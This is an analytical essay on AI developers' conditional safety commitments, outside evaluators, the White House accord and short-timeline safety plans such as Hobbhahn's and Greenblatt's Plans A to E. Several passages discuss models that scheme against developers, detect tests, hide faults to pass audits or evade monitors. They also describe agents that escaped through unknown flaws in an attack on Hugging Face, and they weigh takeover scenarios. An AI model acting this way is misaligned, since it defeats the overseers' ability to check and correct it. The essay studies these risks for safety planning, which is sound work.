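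People who disagree about when models will become dangerous might still accept such a commitment, as an invented example shows. Suppose safeguards cost 20 and prevent harm worth 100 if a model is dangerous, and testing costs 1. One person thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's model will be dangerous, and another thinks 5%. Requiring safeguards without testing is worth 60 to the first person and −15 to the second. Requiring them only if tests show that the model is dangerous is worth 63 and 3, so both prefer the conditional rule.

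But their agreement depends on very good tests. If the tests miss more than about one dangerous model in 20, the first person does better by demanding safeguards immediately. Karnofsky accepted that the approach might never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them in time.

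OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. Under the version in force in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or below. Google DeepMind also described dangerous capability levels, but would decide case by case which safeguards each one needed.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the companies would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not make it safe enough. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

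Karnofsky saw these promises as prototypes. He hoped that companies would spend a year or two finding out which tests and safeguards were practical, and that industry standards and outside audits would follow. On his rough timetable, governments might have been able to start basing regulations on tested practice around late 2026.

### What companies did at the thresholds

The table lists four times Anthropic or OpenAI applied a higher level to a model. OpenAI's requirements come from its April 2025 framework.

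| Date and model | Level | What the level required | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's ASL-3, for chemical and biological weapons | Strong protection against misuse, and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states | Added filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who found ways around them, and tighter security |
| July 2025, ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, for biology | Sufficient safeguards before release | Trained the model to refuse, and monitored its use |
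| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, for cyber | Sufficient safeguards before release | Monitored use, and kept some advanced abilities for vetted users |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, for cyber | Sufficient safeguards during development as well | Limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers; the public version refuses advanced requests |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proof of danger in the first three cases. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI gave similar reasons in its system cards for ChatGPT agent (2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (2026). But with Astra, OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and later named Astra its first model to reach that level in *Path to Astra* (2026).

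These cases are good evidence that companies will add safeguards without waiting for proof, but weaker evidence that they will hold back a product, because in each case the developer judged its safeguards good enough and released the model. The closest test of whether a company would hold back came in August, when OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls.

Companies can also change what a level requires. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025, about a week before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting past the filters, not a few employees stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change so close to the deadline that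 outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or was running out of time.

### Tests that can't rule danger out

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could fully rule out a dangerous capability. A model that fails a test might pass with better instructions, more tools or extra training. Another model might pass only because it had memorised similar problems.

Anthropic originally relied on tests specified in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. This puts the burden of proof on the developer's own safety staff. As models improve, the staff will become unable to make that argument well before anyone can show that a model is dangerous, as happened with biological weapons in 2025. A company is much more likely to respond to such uncertainty by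 adding a filter than by stopping its main project.

The threshold for automated AI R&D is the hardest to judge. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also consider it crossed if AI capabilities were improving at twice the earlier rate, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

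METR's November findings put Anthropic very close to this threshold. Benchmark scores for its models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval. Better statistics would narrow the interval, but people would still have to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI and whether it would continue.

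Specialists can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though she had not seen the unredacted evidence. She noted that in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

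Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only maintaining a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed. That is defensible because the threshold is meant to identify runaway acceleration. Anthropic also admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". But a company asks for a lot of trust when it rewrites a threshold while approaching it and then decides whether it has crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

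*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* extends this worry by imagining a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if, for example, a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their values. Models have since done such things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause now. Nobody made that commitment, and people in 2020 might well have chosen the threshold badly. But developers do change thresholds they have actually set. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that early forms of this ability did not justify those safeguards, and made the threshold a "checkpoint" for further testing.

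### Safeguards that take longer to build than the warning allows

A threshold is useful only if a developer can finish its safeguards after the first warning and before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original testing method included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing could not yet support one.

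In an example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a model would use up a sixfold buffer in roughly ten months. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold growth a year in the same example, the buffer would last roughly five months. Developers would then have less time to build safeguards that had become more urgent.

Some safeguards take longer than that. A company can add a filter to a finished model, but to protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service it may have to change its buildings, computers, suppliers and working habits. OpenAI took about seven months to go from treating a model as High in cyber to naming one Critical. A company that waited for the lower level before starting on the higher level's safeguards would have had only those seven months to put them in place.

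Anthropic's policy shows this problem in practice. The old version would have required, among other protections, security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects. That may be the honest course if nobody yet knows how to meet the standard at an acceptable cost, but a model could then cross the threshold before the protection exists.

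Thresholds can still help developers start preparing earlier. Anthropic said its old policy had forced the security, misuse and testing teams to hire much faster to be ready for ASL-3. It has tried to keep this pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it sets public goals and reports whether it met them. The goals are not firm commitments, and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to lower them just because it is failing to meet them.

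### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. It said that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

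The argument depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, and every developer has a motive to believe that its rivals are more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe depends on which company builds a dangerous model first. The risk is 10% if Anthropic is first and 20% if a rival is, and the two are equally likely, so the overall risk is 15%. If a pause halved Anthropic's risk to 5%, it would reduce the overall risk as long as Anthropic kept more than a one-in-three chance of being first. If the rival's risk were also 10%, the pause would reduce the overall risk as long as Anthropic kept any chance of being first.

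Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated R&D threshold. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

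Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop commitments other developers did not match. His Carnegie paper had suggested an "escape clause" of this kind. But he accepted that many people thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

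A critic replied in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. Some had contrasted it with vaguer promises and invited the critic to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety commitments.

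GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But outsiders could expect less from it in the future. An escape clause that applies only when a named competitor gets close keeps the promise in force the rest of the time, and everyone can see when the company invokes it. Version 3.0 went further by making a delay depend on evidence Anthropic will seldom have about its competitors. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

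### What outside evaluators can add

Outsiders could at least check whether a company has interpreted its own test results honestly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack appeared much earlier in development, and by then a company may already be using a dangerous model internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to training records, monitoring systems and staff.

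Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access" and would publish its findings. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

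Accenture is a questionable choice of watchdog. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free access to their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

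*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

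Under these terms, the evaluators can see less than an employee could. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they cannot read OpenAI's internal chat system and that Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

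Apollo won some useful protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from staff only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

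Employees may still fear losing their jobs if they talk to outside evaluators, and even an evaluator with good formal access will then learn less. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

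METR began investigating the pace of research at Anthropic before the September pledge. Without that investigation, the public would have had only Anthropic's account of how close it was to its threshold. But the company heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but the redactions limit how much people outside the company can learn from an evaluator's access.

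### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models with internal controls, have a team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

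None of the four layers specifies a capability level at which a company must delay a model, so the accord is less demanding in that respect than the Seoul commitments. Its main contribution is extending auditing to companies that had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows how far companies had carried out the September promises by early December. The deadlines come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

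| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | METR's team started in October; Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture |
| OpenAI: the same access | Partly met: four agreements, with narrower access |
| Accord: internal team and outside auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
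| Accord: board committee meets to review compliance | Target of 31 January 2027 |

OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge. The accord could therefore lower expectations if companies treat it as the standard they have to meet.

Even excellent evaluators would solve only part of the problem. They can show that a company has misjudged a test or is late with its safeguards, but none of the terms reported so far lets them delay a model. They also can't keep a company that pauses from falling behind one that doesn't. Preventing that would require the same rule to bind all serious competitors.

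California's SB 53 makes advance commitments partly enforceable by requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic also handles its duties under SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy, so the law does not necessarily enforce the promises in that policy. Penalties for breaking promises also give companies a reason to promise less, which is an argument for legislators to set the thresholds themselves.

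According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may make developers more careful, but it came after the kind of incidents that if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

Anthropic's policy recommends a stronger system, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. This would take the decision away from the company with the most to lose by stopping. The system would need evaluators with enough staff and expertise to disagree with the companies. It would also need similar standards in other countries, since developers it didn't cover could otherwise continue while the rest paused.

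## What would a developer do if powerful AI were two or three years away?

A developer that promises to have safeguards in place when its models reach a danger threshold has to know which safeguards would work. Researchers would have time to find out if the threshold were twenty years away, but if it is two or three years away, the developer must rely on methods that already exist or nearly do. The shorter timeline leaves fewer options, but it also makes planning less speculative because the companies, the type of model and many of the officials are already known.

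People who expect AGI in two years need a detailed plan now, whereas those who expect it in a few decades can reasonably study today's models, try to gain time, and write the plan once it is clearer what AGI will look like.

### Early plans, from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky tried nearcasting, his term for answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were about to arrive in a world much like today's. He imagined a company called Magma that could build it very soon and had a limited lead over its competitors, then asked how Magma should train and test its models and decide when to use them. His later *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommended alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects that succeed commercially, and information security. He thought working on these was enough of a plan for the time being, but acknowledged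 that many of his readers expected "careful" AI projects to do more harm than good.

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then use many copies of it to do the rest of the work. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

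OpenAI's four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher that year, so OpenAI may have chosen its deadline well.

In September 2024, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, which divides the company's work into three periods. In the first, the company prepares while AI still can't do much research alone. In the second, it gets AI systems to do most of the remaining safety research, which Bowman called making them do our homework. In the third, AI is far more capable than people, and the biggest decisions should no longer rest with the company.

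### Hobbhahn's minimum plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn judged these lists inadequate given the stakes, though he accepted that they were never meant as complete plans. He runs Apollo Research but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He complained that nobody had published a detailed plan, and thought models were becoming so capable that it was irresponsible for companies to continue without one. His median forecast for when AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027. He thought even people who expected this later should give his timeline at least a 10% chance.

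Hobbhahn imagined a company that was sure it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice if that delayed it by no more than three months. He assumed that safety researchers would have only better versions of their existing tools, with no scientific breakthroughs in alignment and no major treaty. He thought the company had to, at a minimum, protect its model weights to at least the fourth of RAND's five security levels by the time AI could replace a top researcher. It also had to make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, was not successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

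Hobbhahn put the measures he considered essential in a first layer. The most distinctive was to keep models' reasoning readable. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so people and other software can check it. He wanted companies to preserve this even if it doubled the cost of normal use, or raised it fivefold where the stakes were high. The reasoning also has to be faithful, meaning it reflects why the model acts as it does. He suggested hundreds of tests of faithfulness, because rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning may only teach it to hide its other reasoning.

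If a model's reasoning stays readable, the main defence is simple automated monitors that check what it writes and does for signs of deception or attempts to gain resources and access. Hobbhahn thought these were inexpensive and that nobody had tried very hard to make them work. He argued that every company should have a full team working on them, starting with the models it uses internally for research rather than with customers' chatbots.

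If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the main defence is what Redwood Research calls control, in which the developer assumes that the model is scheming and sets up its work so that it can still be useful but can't do serious damage. Whether the main defence is control or reading the model's reasoning, Hobbhahn wanted the other as a backup. The first layer also included security, research on how scheming develops, and tests of the model's abilities and behaviour.

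His second layer included longer-term research on alignment and on what happens inside models, more openness about companies' plans, and a stronger safety culture. He thought it was too risky to depend on fundamental progress in so short a time. He compared the whole plan to giving a car brakes without considering seat belts or airbags.

Hobbhahn criticised his own plan for stacking safety measures without evidence that they would fail in different situations. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. He wanted experiments to find out which case is closer to the truth. He also noted that a company unwilling to delay by more than three months might not pay double for readable reasoning either.

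A commenter objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any first-layer measure would very likely lead to catastrophe, arguing that a company that read its models' reasoning carefully might well prevent scheming without the backup. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept. This matters for a developer in a hurry, because if every measure were indispensable, a company that couldn't finish one of them might as well give up on the rest.

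### Clymer's order of priorities, and the case for starting with governments

Later in January 2025, Josh Clymer wrote *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* about an imagined responsible developer, also called Magma. Clymer advised Magma to improve its models' capabilities as fast as it could until AI was substantially speeding up its own research. Until then, Magma should spend most of its safety resources on making others aware of the risks, getting ready to have AI systems produce safety research, and preparing extreme security measures.

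This order makes sense if AI will soon be able to do in weeks whatever safety research humans could do before then. But AI that arrives in two years can't persuade a government today, and a secure building takes time to construct even with a very capable designer. Clymer saw three acceptable outcomes for Magma: replacing its human researchers with AI it had good reason to trust, joining a long coordinated pause, or dropping out of the race.

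The weak point is the advice to race at the start. Magma's competitors would see only another company moving as fast as possible, and might speed up in response. Any developer can also believe it is the responsible one. If three companies follow Clymer's advice, all reach the dangerous period sooner and none has much of a lead to use for safety.

Hobbhahn and Clymer both centre their plans on the developer. One reader pointed out in reply to Hobbhahn that his plan assumed governments would not react in time, and so left out work that might make them react. A plan centred on the US government would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and briefings for senior officials by people who had rehearsed the likely objections. It would specify what the trailing companies should do if one developer pulled far ahead. It would also include proposals, prepared in advance, for a national or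 international AI project and for checking that other countries kept an agreement.

The reader accepted that Washington might do nothing, but thought it unwise to be confident either way. Few people had expected ChatGPT to interest the government as much as it did, and Congress had moved quickly after September 11. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea and hoped someone would write it up in detail. The two plans call for different skills. An engineer who builds monitors is useful even if no official ever takes an interest, whereas an adviser with a treaty proposal may achieve nothing for years and then a great deal in a month.

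### Greenblatt's five plans

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combined these possibilities in one scheme. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will exists and how much time that gives for safety work. It also includes a Plan E, for a world in which almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What to do with it |
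|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Use the secured lead for a concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Do urgent safety work, then hand over to AI quickly and imperfectly |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | Use a little computing power to reduce risk and get safety research from AI |
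| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

The best action varies greatly between rows. A safeguard that makes a model half as fast is practical in Plan A and perhaps in Plan C, but a small team in Plan D would never get permission to use it. That team needs measures with so little overhead and inconvenience that its colleagues won't object. *Ten people on the inside*, which grew out of conversations with Greenblatt, similarly grades companies by how much they will give up for safety.

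A developer with less time would drop its slowest projects first. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a 2026 draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen that works out Plan C in detail. They considered copying human minds into computers so that people could work at the speed of AI without having to trust AI. With very low confidence, they guessed this might take three to five years after powerful AI arrives, even with enormous spending. They thought it would be very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C.

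Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. For Plan D, roughly the world of the time, his estimate was 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. In 2026 Greenblatt raised his figure for Plan A to about 19%, so the estimated reduction in risk from moving from Plan D to Plan A fell from 38 percentage points to 26.

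These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they make it possible to compare two kinds of work. On the revised figures, a campaign that made Plan A ten percentage points more likely at the expense of Plan D would reduce the overall risk by 2.6 points. If the world has an even chance of being in Plan D, technical research that cut the risk within that plan from 45% to 40% would reduce the overall risk by 2.5 points. The choice then depends on which is easier, and Greenblatt's figures don't measure that. He recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, and saw a large role for the staff and leaders of AI companies.

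CeSIA's head disagreed, partly because Greenblatt's scheme treats political will as fixed, though people could try to increase it. The essay estimates that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, as saying he now knew of about 40 measures that didn't seem very hard and would probably remove much of the problem. Over the same period, he had become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies would bother to take.

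Judging by the essay's own figures, lack of will seems to be only part of the problem. In ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, the best company scored 35%. A company that copied every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. The remaining 41 points are for things no company does. Some of these may be known but expensive, and others may still need research. The writer, who runs an organisation that briefs policymakers, warns readers to discount the argument for that reason.

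*AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published it, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. For a company that expects AGI in two years, it is mainly a reason to support such a deal while preparing for the likely case that there is no deal.

### Handing safety research to AI

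Nearly all the plans that followed Karnofsky's rely on AI to do most of the safety research. Human researchers probably can't solve alignment in two years, but an AI as good as they are could work faster and in many copies. Hobbhahn imagined it fitting a century of safety research into less than a year. The developer's own task is therefore to make one roughly human-level system safe enough to trust with the next step, rather than to make superintelligence safe.

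In Greenblatt and Larsen's draft of Plan C, the company prepares for the handover until AI roughly triples the pace of its research. It then watches for scheming while using AI for as much safety work as possible. Once models are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, but not yet trustworthy enough, the company stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy. Then it deliberately hands over to the AI systems, which decide how to build their successors and deal with competitors. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, this is safe only if the first systems are aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation they build is more so.

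The obvious worry is that flawed systems would check flawed work. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 faulty results. An independent reviewer who catches 90% of faults would let ten through. A reviewer built from the same model may share the blind spot that caused the faults, and might let 80 through. If the reviewer is scheming, it may let through the faults that matter most. People could check everything themselves, but that would use up the time they hoped to save. If a project takes 100 days and ten of them are human checking, even an infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times faster. To make it 100 times faster, people would have to do all their checking in one day.

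Greenblatt and Larsen think that beyond a certain point a more capable AI wouldn't produce more usable research, because people would have to slow it down until they understood what it was doing. They worry most about conceptual questions that no experiment can settle. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its creators conceded that making AI philosophically competent enough for this may be very difficult, that it may not happen by default, and that they should have thought about it more carefully.

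Some safety work is much easier to check. A better monitor catches more test cases, and a security flaw is either there or not. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of this kind of work, in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. It is the most direct evidence so far that AI can do part of safety research. But someone had to choose the targets, and the failures that would matter most in a handover are ones nobody has noticed. Reducing a failure is also easier than removing it, and a model that stops failing a test may have learned to recognise the test. Anthropic was also studying its own approach, so an outside replication would be very valuable.

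METR's November results suggest that these abilities are uneven. AI sped up Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, but models produced nothing useful when METR asked them to design evaluations, which is a safety task. If AI helps capabilities research more than safety research, companies will reach the handover point before the safety research is ready for it.

A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes how a developer could make progress without relying on any single check. The developer audits a model at several stages using many different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier version and trains it again. This works as long as the audits find different things. If models keep failing in the same ways, according to the post, the developer should change plans and explain as well as it can why alignment doesn't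 seem tractable. Retraining repeatedly risks producing a model that passes the audits by luck or by hiding its faults.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a related complaint about Google's April 2025 plan, which the essay rates as the best from any leading company. By the essay's count, eight conditions must hold for the plan to work. The plan is more robust where it has alternatives. For example, it can succeed if the first AI to work as a researcher is aligned, or if people can easily tell that it isn't. A developer can therefore improve its chances by adding alternatives as well as by making each step more reliable.

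After a successful handover, a developer would still have to deal with competitors. Greenblatt and Larsen list several options, including sharing a cheap alignment method, staying ahead of everyone, pressing for regulation, and sabotage. They also mention that the leading company might take over the world. If its AI did this on the company's orders, the company would have avoided an AI takeover, but humans would still have seized power.

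They expect most companies to scale too fast and keep people nominally in charge until those people can no longer follow what is happening, rather than hand over carefully. They also wrote that AI takeover was arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C itself. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 45% for Plan D, which assumes much less caution, although the roadmap is a rough draft by two people.

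### The plans compared with late 2026

Hobbhahn's forecast has held up well. He expected that in 2026 AI would do eight-hour machine learning tasks reliably and sometimes do good original research. METR estimates that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. That is a lower standard than Hobbhahn's, but the AI Futures Project now shares his date of 2027 for AI replacing researchers. Developers have done less well at what he and the other planners asked of them. The verdicts in the table are rough judgements as of early December 2026.

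| What the plans asked for | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing demonstrations of misaligned behaviour | Laboratory studies showed it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Done |
| Readable, faithful reasoning | OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor | Partly lost |
| Monitoring of models inside the company | OpenAI extended it to its more capable models with tools, but only after the July attack | Partly done |
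| Security at RAND's fourth level | Anthropic made roughly this level a recommendation for the industry | Not done |
| Tests of behaviour as well as ability | Companies and outsiders run them, but models increasingly detect tests | Partly done |
| Detailed public plans | Companies publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic a roadmap of goals it can change | Partly done |
| Agreement on what evidence would stop development | Four leading developers weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally | Mostly lost |
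| A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power for alignment | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months | Lost |
| Safety research by AI | Automated researchers mitigated ten target failures in Anthropic's study | Partly done |
| Government involvement | A few states passed laws, and the White House accord has no legal force | Partly done |

The loss of readable reasoning is the most serious change for Hobbhahn's plan, because his main defence depended on reading that reasoning. Reasoning that is "harder to monitor" may still be readable, and OpenAI told others about the problem, as he had asked developers to do. But he also wanted such news to change priorities. A developer that can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning should move staff and money into control measures that don't need it. Companies can also damage this safeguard through carelessness. *The current bottleneck is political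 will, not research* notes that Anthropic more than once accidentally trained models in ways that rewarded good-looking reasoning.

The Hugging Face attack was partly due to neglect of known methods, since OpenAI wasn't running monitors that it later thought would have caught the agents early. But the agents also escaped through flaws nobody had known about, and more willingness to use known methods wouldn't alone have fixed those.

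In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Checking before training is better than checking before release, because the behaviour behind the July attack began in training. *Ten people on the inside* describes safety cases strict enough that overall risk would be minimal if every developer followed them, but says competition will probably prevent this. Safety cases before training are also technically difficult, because the model doesn't exist yet and the developer has to predict what it will be able to do. Hobbhahn listed reliable prediction of this kind as an unsolved problem.

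On Greenblatt's scale, the leading companies seem to be between Plans C and D. OpenAI delayed expensive work after the July attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside evaluators, which is more than a small team in Plan D could have arranged. But Plan C needs a leading company willing to spend months of its lead on safety, and no company has shown that it is. *Have we already lost?*, an early 2026 reflection on the plans of 2024, concluded that the answer was no, but that the situation looked much worse than it had two years before.

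A company that expects to automate its research during 2027 can no longer do everything on Hobbhahn's list in time. It can improve its monitors in weeks and run behaviour tests throughout its next training run. But Hobbhahn warned in January 2025 that some of the security protections needed when research is automated take years to develop, and would exist only if a developer started before they seemed urgent. A company that didn't start then would have to delay automation until the protections were ready, or go ahead with weights that a foreign intelligence service could probably steal.

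## When would slowing AI development help most?

A developer that needs another year to secure its models could get that year by slowing down. But delay is hard to get and can easily be wasted. Pausing uses up a company's lead over its competitors, and ordering a pause uses up a government's political support. During a delay, people also keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might help cure. If the world can manage only a year or two of delay in total, its timing matters a great deal.

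### Spending delay now or saving it

The main reason to slow AI development later rather than sooner is that safety researchers learn most from the systems that are actually dangerous. Once a developer has built something close to AGI, its staff can isolate the system, look for ways to make it fail, correct it, and use it to speed up their own research.

The main reason to slow down earlier is that laws, secure data centres and treaties take years to create, so a six-month pause just before release comes too late. An early slowdown also helps even if nobody can recognise the critical moment. It may be easier to agree on too, because a company about to finish a very valuable product will find it hard to stop, and so will a government that expects a military advantage from it.

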